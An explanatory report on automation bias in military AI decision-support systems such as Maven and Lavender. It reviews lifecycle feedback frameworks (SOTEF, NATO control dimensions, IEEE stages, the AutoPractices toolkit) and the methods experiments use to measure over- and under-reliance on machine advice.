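# Feedback and Communication Across the AI Lifecycle as Safeguards Against Automation Bias in Military Decisions

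## Automation bias and the use of AI advice in military decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy in the situation warrants. It is a particular concern for armed forces because many now use AI to sort intelligence, identify objects in imagery and suggest targets, while leaving the formal decision to a person who may accept wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a Political Declaration on military AI that asks states to train personnel against automation bias.

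Training is one remedy for automation bias. Another is for the people who build, test and use a system to tell each other what it does, where it fails and what happened when someone relied on it. Whether this communication helps depends on what causes the over-reliance, which in military settings may be something other than the operator's trust in the system.

### What a decision-support system does

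A decision-support system is software that gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations and leaves the formal decision to them. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, contrast these systems with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has switched them on. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it at once, whereas a decision-support system's misidentification causes harm only if a person acts on it.

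Militaries have used simple decision support systems for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of software that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and an officer who doubted it could redo the calculation. Machine-learning systems instead extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output. The three researchers are also wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps.

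The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, shows how much can happen before a decision reaches a commander. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with AI for surveillance footage. The Pentagon first turned to this kind of AI to reduce human error. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) covers a public demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained that people who stare at screens for sixteen hours get tired and miss things.

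Suppose a drone films a vehicle beside a building. The video enters a platform that combines it with satellite pictures, radar, signals intelligence and other sources. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A computer-vision model classifies the object and puts a yellow box around it on the analyst's screen. The analyst reviews the label and, with a few clicks, moves the detection into a targeting workflow. A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike the vehicle, and the user compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel. The chosen option becomes a course of action, which a commander with the authority to use force approves or rejects. The order can go out from the same interface, and the team watches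 the result through surveillance feeds.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let analysts query the data in ordinary English and ask for possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude had filled that role up to the time CSIS wrote, but in 2026 the Pentagon and the company clashed over limits on military use, and the Pentagon has signed agreements with other suppliers. If the model changes, users who have learned the old model's weaknesses may have to learn the new one's.

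Before a commander sees the recommendation, other people and several pieces of software have already made many decisions, including what counts as a launcher and which weapons are worth listing. Some of the underlying data may be years old, and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, made that concern urgent.

Use of Maven has grown fast. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that it had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That is one every four minutes, but many teams work in parallel, and the average does not measure how long anyone spent on a given target. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record,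 a formal acquisition programme with steadier funding, by the end of September. The Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the Coast Guard included the system in its plans in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

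The public evidence for Maven's value is mostly about speed and manpower. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with roughly 20 people to match the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but gives no rate of wrong identifications to support the claim about rigour and judgement.

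### Over-reliance, aversion and calibrated reliance

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who tested cadets at the West Point military academy against members of the public, divide automation bias into the usual two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice. For example, an analyst might see a yellow box around a bus, read the label "missile launcher" and pass it on, although the bus's windows are visible in the picture. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, the model might miss a real launcher under netting, and an analyst who would have spotted it in an unmarked video moves on to the next feed. Omission errors are harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen to question.

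In algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, people reject machine advice that is correct or more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A navy that only taught its crews to trust machines less would make this kind of accident more likely.

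A military wants calibrated reliance, which means that users follow machine advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, as far as they can tell the two apart. Sometimes this requires a lot of deference. During catapult launches from US aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots monitor the launch but keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the climb-out angle better than they can and manual correction makes crashes more likely. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) uses this case to show that a person can stay responsible for an outcome without directly controlling it. An imagery analyst might likewise accept a model's vehicle labels in images of open desert, where testers found it reliable, but check the same labels closely in images of a crowded town, where nobody had tested it.

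The words "as far as the user can tell" matter here. Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 vehicles correctly, an unaided analyst labels 80 correctly, and nothing on the screen distinguishes the model's five wrong labels from the rest. An analyst who wants the most correct labels should accept all of them, and accepting the five wrong ones is not evidence of automation bias. More vigilance would not help much, but information from someone else would, such as a tester who knows that the errors cluster in dust or at dusk.

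### When the pressure comes from elsewhere

A machine's output can influence a decision more than it should, even if the person using it is fully sceptical. The wider term for this is "undue influence", which includes automation bias. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, written for the US National Defense University, describe how tempo reduces the time for deliberation while the ranking, framing and narrowing of information constrain independent judgement. Orders can also constrain judgement, and more directly.

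The fullest public examples come from Israel's campaign in Gaza. The Israeli military used a tool called Habsora, or the Gospel, to generate targets such as tunnels and rockets. It used another, called Lavender, to score people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. The most detailed account of how analysts worked with these tools is a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald and based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

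Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the AI system produced 100 a day. The Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours, so vetting 100 targets would take between five and 500 analyst-hours a day. An analyst who has only three minutes may strongly doubt a recommendation but be unable to act on that doubt.

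Framing affects people even when they have time to think. One soldier told the Post that commanders ordered his unit to estimate civilian presence for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings. The analysts divided the number of people in a district, which they inferred from phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision on whether to bomb. For example, if the tower registered 200 phones in a district of 1,000 residents, the result would be 20 per cent and the light would be green. If only half the people present had a working phone, the true figure would be 40 per cent. The soldier objected that the method ignored dead batteries and children without phones. A commander who saw only the green light would have had no reason to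 raise either point.

Software can estimate the probability that a label is correct, but a person has to set the threshold for acting on it. If a commander regards a wrong strike as nine times as bad as a missed target, acting on a label makes sense only if its chance of being correct is above 90 per cent. If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. An operator under orders to apply a low threshold will forward many wrong targets even without over-trusting the software.

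### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known account of Lavender is journalist Yuval Abraham's report *‘Lavender’* (2024) in +972 Magazine. Its intelligence sources, as summarised by Fortune (2024), said that the system learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives from phone data, photographs and social connections, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. They said that its list held as many as 37,000 people at one point, and that Israeli intelligence knew the system to be about 90 per cent accurate. If that means one in ten people flagged was not a militant, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 non-militants.

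On this account, human review did little to catch such mistakes. In the central passage, excerpted by Longreads (2024), one source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, enough to confirm that it was a man. The same passage reports that the army had given sweeping approval for officers to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to examine the raw intelligence behind them. Although such brief review resembles automation bias, the officers may not have overtrusted the tool, since the army knew its error rate and did not require them to check further.

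The Israeli military rejects this account. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. Kahn and colleagues also question the account in a footnote. Based on the Post's investigation, they judge that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted, in other words Israel's rules of engagement.

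That investigation supports them only in part. Two people told the Post that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. Commanders set that threshold, and lowering it explains why more wrong targets could get through even if analysts trusted the software no more than before. The vetting times of three minutes to five hours are also hard to reconcile with 20 seconds as a general rule. But the Post's sources also described strikes by poorly trained soldiers without any corroboration, and periods when the only check required was that the target was male. The second detail closely matches +972's account. So the reply corrects the explanation more than the facts, and it leaves open whether the accepted confidence levels were reasonable. Commanders can also overrate a machine, and some leaders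 inside the intelligence unit worried that the machine's predictions carried too much weight.

Outsiders cannot settle how often each explanation holds because, as Nadibaidze and colleagues point out, it is hard to establish the exact role of such a system in a particular use of force without privileged access. But the two explanations call for different remedies. If analysts trusted Lavender too much, better information about its errors might have changed what they did. If they were carrying out a policy, that information had to reach and persuade whoever set the policy.

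### Why a human with the final say is not enough

Governments often answer concerns about military AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. The Israeli military requires an officer to sign off on every recommendation from its data-processing systems, an intelligence official told the Post. Sources for both +972 and the Post said that officers continued to sign off, but that less work went into each approval, sometimes almost none.

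Kahn argues that a "human-in-the-loop" gives a false sense of security. Automation bias is a fault in how people judge machine advice, so a person's approval cannot count as an independent safeguard against it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a passive approver. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported significantly more automation-bias errors when people worked with consistently accurate automation than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved several hundred correct labels in a row has had little practice at catching a wrong one.

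The person making the final decision may also lack the information needed to check the AI's advice. In the Israeli intelligence unit, an analyst could click through to the data behind a prediction, but the reports for senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew. Without that information, even a careful commander could not have adjusted for the software's weaknesses.

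Human judgement is still useful. Kahn thinks militaries may be better placed than companies to manage automation bias, because they can control how their people use a system through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. In her view, these conditions protect against the bias, and people other than the user have to create them.

### The people involved, and what makes a feedback loop

Developers build the models and software. Maven's developers have included Palantir and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced computer-vision models. Testers check that a system meets its specification and works for its purpose, a process called test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Integrators fit a finished system to an organisation's data and routines. Palantir is Maven's main software integrator, and the Marine Corps has told each of its commands to name an implementation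 lead, who will presumably do some of this work locally. Operators, such as imagery analysts and weapons controllers, work with the system directly. Commanders authorise its use or act on its output. Annett and Giordano observe that as systems gain autonomy, authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and it becomes less clear who answers for a result.

Much of the communication between these people goes one way. A tester's report that a model fails at dusk can help an operator immediately, but it doesn't change the model. A feedback loop returns information about results to someone who can change the system, its data or its use. For example, Maven's interface lets analysts validate the labels that the AI produces. This creates a feedback loop if their corrections reach a developer who retrains the model, or a commander who stops using it at dusk. A correction that stays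 in a log fixes only one label.

A feedback loop can also carry the wrong information. Annett and Giordano warn that when the same data systems inform a decision and measure its effects, people infer outcomes instead of observing them, and errors can reinforce themselves. Surveillance footage of a collapsed building confirms that the weapon hit, but not who was inside. Establishing that requires ground truth, which is knowledge of the facts that does not depend on the system's output. Without it, every accurate strike on a wrongly chosen target goes into the record as a success, and the developers and commanders who study that record learn to trust the system's recommendations more.

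## Who passes what to whom across the life of a military AI system

The lifecycle of a military AI system runs from policy and design through development, testing and use to revision and retirement. People at each stage learn things that people at other stages need to know. Several research groups have mapped these exchanges, and the map built most explicitly around feedback comes from the Dutch research institute TNO. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) proposes four connected loops, together called the Socio-Technical Feedback (SOTEF) loop. The loop is "socio-technical" because it treats the software, the people who work with it and their organisation as a single system.

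### Tracking and tracing

The aim of SOTEF is meaningful human control, the requirement that humans stay in control of military operations and morally responsible for them. States have not agreed on a definition, so Heijnen and colleagues start from two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who deploy it. The second, tracing, is that every outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

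Suppose a commander wants an automatic gun to stop car bombs without killing passers-by. If nobody gave the gun a way to detect pedestrians, and it fires at a car while someone is walking behind it, the system fails on tracking. If nobody can establish afterwards who approved the gun without that ability, the system also fails on tracing.

Both conditions depend on communication. The designers have to learn the commander's reasons and hear about cases where the gun's behavior did not reflect them. Tracing requires a record of who decided what, and ideally of what they knew at the time. An officer who approved the gun without understanding it would satisfy the tracing condition as Heijnen and colleagues word it, because an investigator could identify the officer, but that officer would have been in no position to prevent the death.

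### Four loops at different speeds

Policymakers, legislators and lawyers run the governance loop, which is the slowest. They decide which laws and principles apply, such as NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, and pass them to the designers. In the design loop, designers from several disciplines decide what the humans and the AI will each do, and turn broad values into requirements that developers can implement. For instance, if the system has to warn an operator of unsafe situations, the designers must specify what counts as unsafe and how the software can assess it. They also send ideas for new uses of AI back to the policymakers, who may need to write new rules for them.

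In the development loop, developers build the software, other staff set up the training and organisation around it, and testers check the result. Sometimes a developer finds that the technology cannot meet a requirement within the designers' limits. Heijnen and colleagues want a process for reporting this, because otherwise the developer may settle a moral question alone while writing the code. The operation loop is the fastest and covers configuring the system for a mission, using it and reviewing what happened. The reviews can go back to any of the other groups and may lead to a new design or even new rules.

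Heijnen and colleagues also sort methods of control by how long they take to affect the system's behaviour: less than ten seconds, up to a day, or more than a day. Every governance, design and development method on their list takes more than a day. The faster methods are all in the operation loop, such as having a remote operator take over from an AI when something unexpected happens. So if an operator has only seconds to judge a machine's advice, what testers and developers know about its weaknesses must reach the operator beforehand.

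### The guns at the gate

Heijnen and colleagues illustrate SOTEF with an invented military base in a city. For months, attackers have driven cars full of explosives at the gate, and the cars look like ordinary traffic until they accelerate. The base commander has authorised remotely activated rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle. Once a human guard has given the order, the guns can fire automatically inside a target zone marked out in advance. Space is so tight that base staff sometimes have to be in the zone. The guns may therefore hit a bystander, and the guard may also misidentify a vehicle. The published account of the loops in this case is short, but we can infer from it what each person would need to learn.

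Before the guns enter service, lawyers review them under existing rules on weapons. The lawyers need to learn from testers how often the guns hit something other than the target, and from the commander how crowded the zone gets. Policymakers may then restrict the guns' use. Heijnen and colleagues list a ban on using an AI system in urban environments as one governance method, which would rule out the guns at this base. The commander would have to know about such a ban before installing the guns, and the policymakers would need to hear from the commander what the base would lose without them.

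The legal review leads to design requirements, such as those for the guard's screen and for what the guns do automatically if something fails. At this stage the designers need to learn from the guards. A car 100 metres from the gate and travelling at 60 kilometres an hour arrives in six seconds. A guard who needs four of those seconds to notice the car has two left to read a screen, so a written explanation of the software's reasoning would be useless at that moment. The designers can also change the surroundings. Heijnen and colleagues mention fencing off the area where an AI works, which at the gate might keep some of the staff out of the line of fire.

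During development, engineers collect images of representative "hostile vehicles" to train the software. They need the guards and the intelligence staff to tell them what past attacks looked like. If all the pictures show vans, because the first attackers drove vans, the software may flag a harmless bakery van and miss a saloon car with a bomb in it. The guard may rely too much on the software if it helps to identify vehicles.

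The testers' results can mislead a guard who doesn't know the local traffic and attack figures. Suppose the software catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags one harmless vehicle in 1,000. A tester could fairly report that it is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. But if 1,000 vehicles pass the gate every day and there is one attack a month, the guard will see about 30 false alarms for every real one. A guard who knows only the tester's figure may think that an alarm almost certainly means an attack, when the chance is about 3 per cent. To judge an alarm correctly, the guard needs the false-alarm rate from the tester and the traffic and attack figures from the base's staff.

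Between development and operation, someone has to configure the guns for this particular gate. The commander sets the target zone and decides when the guards may arm the guns. To do this, the commander needs to know from the testers which conditions they covered. Heijnen and colleagues think people often neglect this step and lack methods for it. For the guns, the obvious time to do it is just before they go into use. Software that classifies objects from always-on sensors, as some military image analysis does, may have no such moment unless the designers define one.

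During a shift, the guard needs the system to show whether it is working properly, and the commander to say how high the threat is and whether any staff are in the zone. After an alarm, someone has to find out what the vehicle was, for example by searching it. The guard should also report harmless cars that the software flagged but the guard let through, since these leave no damage to investigate. Trainers can use these reports to teach other guards, and engineers can use them to retrain the model. A run of near misses involving base staff might lead the designers to build the fence, or the policymakers to tighten the rules. Heijnen and colleagues also want a design review if the commander decides not to use the guns at all.

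### What it takes for the guard to be in control

The guard can receive plenty of information and still not be in control. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, written at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, use six dimensions of human control that a NATO research team developed:

- freedom to choose among the available courses of action
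- the ability to change the system's behaviour, either in real time or through limits set in advance
- enough time to decide and intervene
- sufficient understanding of the situation
- sufficient understanding of the system, including the provenance and accuracy of its information and the reasons for its recommendations
- the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances.

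Each of these is a matter of degree. Telling the guard more can directly improve the last three, but the first three depend mostly on design and orders. A guard who learns the false-alarm rate still has only six seconds. To get more time, the guard must persuade someone else to act, such as a designer who can trigger the alarm earlier or a commander who can move the barrier further up the road. The Israeli analysts who had three minutes to vet a target were in a similar position.

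Boardman and McNeish warn that an organisation may include a human mainly to satisfy policy. That person has little real influence but takes the blame when something goes wrong, like the crumple zone of a car. The six dimensions offer some protection against this if the military writes them into its contracts. A later NATO group drafted sample requirements, including one that a system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with something measurable. For the gate, this might be a number of seconds, which testers could check by putting guards in a simulator. Through this requirement, the military would pass the guards' needs to the developer, who would have to meet them.

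Sometimes nobody can supervise a system in real time, because an enemy has jammed communications or a defensive weapon must react too quickly. Boardman and McNeish point out that people then have to exercise control earlier, by limiting where, when and how the system may act. The people who set those limits need the same understanding of the system that an operator would otherwise need.

### Touchpoints and layers of oversight

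Boardman and McNeish also describe the "sunrise" diagram, which the UK submitted to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons in 2020. Its inner layer has six stages in the life of a weapon, the next gives examples of activities at each stage, and the outer layer adds wider influences such as regulation and standards. The diagram marks "touchpoints", places where people can exert control over the weapon or make control possible. It is a good way to see how many people affect what happens at the gate. But touchpoints only show where decisions are made, so someone still has to work out what each decision-maker needs to be told.

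Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues designed a grid that gets closer to this. Its rows are governance, the socio-technical layer of users and organisations, and the technical layer. Its columns are before, during and after deployment. Boardman and McNeish consider it perhaps the most comprehensive framework in the research literature and fill its cells with examples. In the "after" column, if the guns injured a member of staff, engineers would use the recorded data to retrain the software, the base would analyse the incident and review its training, and policymakers would evaluate whether their policy worked. A military that fills in the grid for its own system can see whether it has many checks before deployment but almost none afterwards.

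The second NATO group's own lifecycle ends with a debrief, in which people ask whether the system is working as intended and whether they are using it as intended. Boardman and McNeish think this matters most just after a system enters service, after someone retrains its model, and when the system moves to a new environment. At the gate, a software update might halve the false alarms from vans but perform worse at dusk. Guards who had learned to distrust the software on vans would now be wary in the wrong cases, and someone would need to tell them.

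### Nine stages and the people at each

The Standards Association of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, divides the lifecycle more finely in *A Framework for Human Decision-Making Through the Lifecycle* (2024). The framework has nine stages, some of which can overlap. It is meant to help people identify the technical conditions for meeting legal requirements and determine who is responsible at each point. It also covers work that continues throughout the lifecycle, including the transfer of responsibility and knowledge from one group to the next.

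Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025), argue that governments now have to spell out their principles for military AI in practical terms, including what it means for people to exercise agency when they work with these systems. Their research group then asked 49 experts from around the world for suitable practices. The resulting toolkit, the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), contains 54 sets of practices arranged by the IEEE's stages. It defines agency as the capacity to understand and foresee a system's effects, decide in time what to do, and act in a way that affects the system's use.

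This is close to the six NATO dimensions, but the toolkit applies it to everyone in the lifecycle, including procurement officials and developers. One reason is that early choices limit later ones. Commanders may have less agency than they think, because someone decided years earlier which options the software would show them.

The table shows whom the toolkit expects to act at each stage, with an example of what they could pass on.

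| Stage | Who mainly acts | What they could pass on, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before development | Political and strategic decision-makers | Permitted uses and limits, to everyone who works on the system later |
| 2. Research and development | Designers, researchers, developers | Gaps in the training data, such as coverage of only one region, to those who decide where to use the system |
| 3. Procurement | Procurement officials | Ways in which the product may depart from the original objectives, to the people who will work with it |
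| 4. TEVV | Test engineers, legal and ethical advisers | Situations in which the model performs worst, to people across the lifecycle |
| 5. Training and human-system integration | Officials who design and run training | How to cross-check outputs and recognise failures, to operators and commanders |
| 6. Political and strategic considerations | Political leaders, military officials | Whether AI is the right tool for a task, to those planning to use it |
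| 7 and 8. Operational command and tactical use | Commanders, operators, other users | How the system is changing in use, to testers |
| 9. Review, reuse or retirement | Commanders involved in past deployments | Findings of the review, to decision-makers and developers |

Armed forces that buy off-the-shelf systems from private companies may find it hard to involve users in the table's first two stages, as the toolkit acknowledges. If they can't, the guards' knowledge of how attacks unfold reaches the developer only after the main design choices have been made, when changes are likely to cost more. The toolkit also warns against applying lessons from one context directly to another.

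The AutoPractices Project expects constant feedback between lifecycle stages to improve people's understanding of a system, strengthen accountability and prevent undue influence by AI. Bode (2026), who led the project, made a similar case to diplomats at a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026. She added that users need ways to contest a system's output by checking it against other data and intelligence. This seems right for an analyst who has an hour to make those checks, but a guard at a gate would not have time for them.

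The toolkit is more cautious in its details, noting that some feedback loops do not improve human agency and that documentation alone does not reduce risk. A guard may fill in a form after every false alarm, but will soon stop reporting honestly if the commander treats the forms as complaints.

### The integrator between developer and user

Although the fifth stage has "human-system integration" in its name, the toolkit assigns it mainly to training officials and gives integrators no separate role. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue in *Integrators at War* that this neglect is common. Nobody notices integrators when they do their job well, and when something goes wrong, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error".

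At the gate, an integrator would connect the software to the base's cameras and radios. Suppose these cameras hang higher than those that took the training images, so they capture mostly roofs. The integrator may be the only person who knows about both sets of cameras and can warn the developer, who has never visited the base, and the guard, who has never seen the training images.

Müller and colleagues give a historical example of a technology that failed in use. In 1942, American codebreakers suspected that the Japanese codeword "AF" stood for Midway. They sent a fake message that Midway was short of water, and soon read a Japanese report that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues believe that better integration, above all better user education, would have led to different habits, such as using several codewords for the same place.

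They also compare the typical strengths of AI developers, integrators and users. In their view, developers have serious gaps in five of ten areas, including feedback loops. Users have serious gaps in three, all related to interpreting the system and its outputs, and integrators have one, in planning for emergencies. These ratings are best read as an informed guess, because they come from the three researchers' own experience working with mathematicians and AI experts.

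Integrators may know about a problem and still keep quiet. Some are outside consultants on temporary contracts, and their users may be generals or ministers who can overrule or dismiss them. Müller and colleagues recommend treating integration as a senior, safety-critical job, with mandatory training and regular facilitated discussions with users. That would help, but sending every message through the integrator would be a mistake. If the guard can reach the developer only through a contractor who fears losing the contract, the contractor may not pass on bad news.

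*Integrators at War* is about decisions to go to war, where feedback is especially poor because nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise. At the gate, a search can show whether the car held a bomb, so integrators who work on targeting have more to learn from if someone does the search.

### How far anyone has tried these frameworks

There is little evidence that any of this works in practice. The base in Heijnen and colleagues' example is invented, and when they published it they were still applying SOTEF to realistic cases. They assume that combining methods will lead to better behaviour, but accept that no single method guarantees it. They also admit that the openness and cooperation SOTEF relies on are rare, and that the people it needs may lack the time or money to take part.

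Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge that much of the current work on governance consists of committees and debates, which are "often one-time exercises". These bodies hear about experience with particular systems only when a public event draws attention to it. If a committee writes principles for the gate guns and then disbands, nobody at that level will receive the guards' reports, and the principles will stay the same even if the reports show that they do not work.

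Heijnen and colleagues also deliberately avoid giving each group fixed duties in SOTEF, because these depend on the methods a project chooses. The AutoPractices toolkit comes closer to a list of duties, but it leaves the details to each organisation. To turn either into duties that someone could check, a military would have to write specific rules. For example, a rule could require the test team to send the guard commander the new false-alarm rates for day, dusk and night within two days of a software update.

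Boardman and McNeish say that developing specific methods will take significant further work. They expect that reassessing human control quickly during an operation will be hard, and harder still when several AI systems interact. The AutoPractices Project collected its practices through surveys, interviews and workshops, and notes that armed forces already apply many of them to other military systems. This suggests that the practices are feasible, but it doesn't show that they reduce over-reliance on AI. None of these works, including those by Heijnen and colleagues and by Müller and colleagues, reports a trial that measured whether users made fewer commission or omission errors.

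The frameworks agree on a good deal, but their authors have worked together, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had reached it. Boardman and McNeish thank Heijnen and another SOTEF author, Jurriaan van Diggelen, as members of the NATO group whose work they draw on. Bode also co-chaired the IEEE research group on AI in defence, as Bode and Nadibaidze (2024) note in *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework*.

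For now, the frameworks are most useful for finding missing communication channels. For example, the Israeli intelligence unit's reports did not show senior commanders which findings came from an algorithm. Checking the reports against the six NATO dimensions would have revealed this omission, because understanding a system includes knowing where its information comes from. Experiments would be needed to establish whether the commanders would have decided differently with that knowledge.

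## How over-reliance on machine advice is measured

Errors caused by automation bias are hard to count because a wrong final decision is not by itself evidence of over-reliance. An analyst who labels a bus as a missile launcher after the software did the same might have made that mistake without the software.

Researchers usually measure over-reliance by asking the person twice. The analyst looks at the picture, records an answer, sees the machine's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 used this method. Researchers treat the first answer as what the person would have decided without help. It also lets them calculate how well an ideal user could have done by combining that answer with the machine's advice, which is the benchmark in *A Decision Theoretic Framework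 for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024).

If the first answer and the advice agree, researchers can't infer anything about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, because the person had already reached that answer alone. With a yes-or-no question, that leaves two kinds of informative case, and each has its own error rate:

- **Over-reliance:** of the cases where the person was first right and the machine wrong, the share in which the person switched to the wrong advice.
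- **Under-reliance:** of the cases where the person was first wrong and the machine right, the share in which the person did not switch.

Some researchers use the same counts to report how often people resisted wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines "relative self-reliance" as the share of people who kept a right answer despite wrong advice, so an over-reliance rate of 30 per cent is a relative self-reliance of 70 per cent. It defines "relative AI reliance" as the share who switched from a wrong answer to right advice.

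Ten of the 22 experiments instead used an older definition, which counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. Under that definition, the analyst who would have mislabelled the bus anyway is over-relying. The "over-reliance rates" in two papers can therefore measure different things.

Asking twice also makes the task less realistic. A Maven analyst sees the yellow box along with the picture, without first giving an answer. People who have just given an answer may be more likely to defend it, so these experiments may understate over-reliance in real use.

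### How a remedy can cut over-reliance and worsen decisions

Suppose a military tests a warning that tells analysts to be sceptical of the software. It gives the analysts 200 cases. In 100 of them, the analysts' initial answer was right and the software's was wrong, and in the other 100 the reverse was true.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| First right, machine wrong: switched to wrong advice | 30 | 15 |
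| First right, machine wrong: kept the right answer | 70 | 85 |
| First wrong, machine right: switched to right advice | 60 | 30 |
| First wrong, machine right: kept the wrong answer | 40 | 70 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 200 | 130 | 115 |

The warning halved over-reliance, from 30 to 15 per cent, but under-reliance rose from 40 to 70 per cent, and the analysts made 15 fewer correct decisions. They switched to the machine's advice half as often, whether it was good or bad, and did not get any better at telling the two apart.

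A better remedy would help analysts tell right switches from wrong ones. For example, if a tester's note about errors at dusk cut the wrong switches to 15 and left the 60 right switches unchanged, the analysts would make 145 correct decisions.

The result also depends on how common each kind of case is. The warning prevents 15 errors per 100 cases in which only the analyst is right, and causes 30 per 100 cases in which only the model is right. It therefore reduces total errors only if the first kind is more than twice as common as the second, which it usually isn't when the model is good. For example, a model might label 95 per cent of vehicles correctly and an analyst 80 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, then out of 1,000 vehicles, only the analyst will be right on about 40 and only the model on about 190. The warning would prevent six errors and cause 57.

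A military might still accept this trade if the six errors were strikes on buses and the 57 were missed launchers. But rejecting correct advice can also kill civilians, as when the crew of the Vincennes overrode a correct identification. Researchers therefore have to report both error rates and, ideally, the harm each error would have caused.

This trade-off appears in two studies. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice but less likely to resist incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that splitting up combined advice improved reliance overall, although participants overrode incorrect advice less often.

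Many experiments also report simpler measures that cannot reveal the trade-off between too much reliance and too little. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched answers. Neither measure shows whether the advice was right. Sixteen studies reported final accuracy, which shows whether a remedy helped but not whether the remaining errors came from too much reliance or too little. Only two of the 22 studies used people with relevant expertise, so most of this research provides little evidence about trained operators.

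### Nine thousand adults and the aircraft task

The largest experiment with a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), which surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, China and Russia. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

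Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a short guide to its features. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each answer whether they were right. Ten scored rounds followed, five easier and five harder. In these, respondents had ten or seven seconds, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden.

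After each first answer, most respondents received advice from a "team member". Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied three things about it:

- whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained
- whether the advice was right or wrong.

That makes eight conditions. In the ninth, the control, respondents received no advice and could not change their answer.

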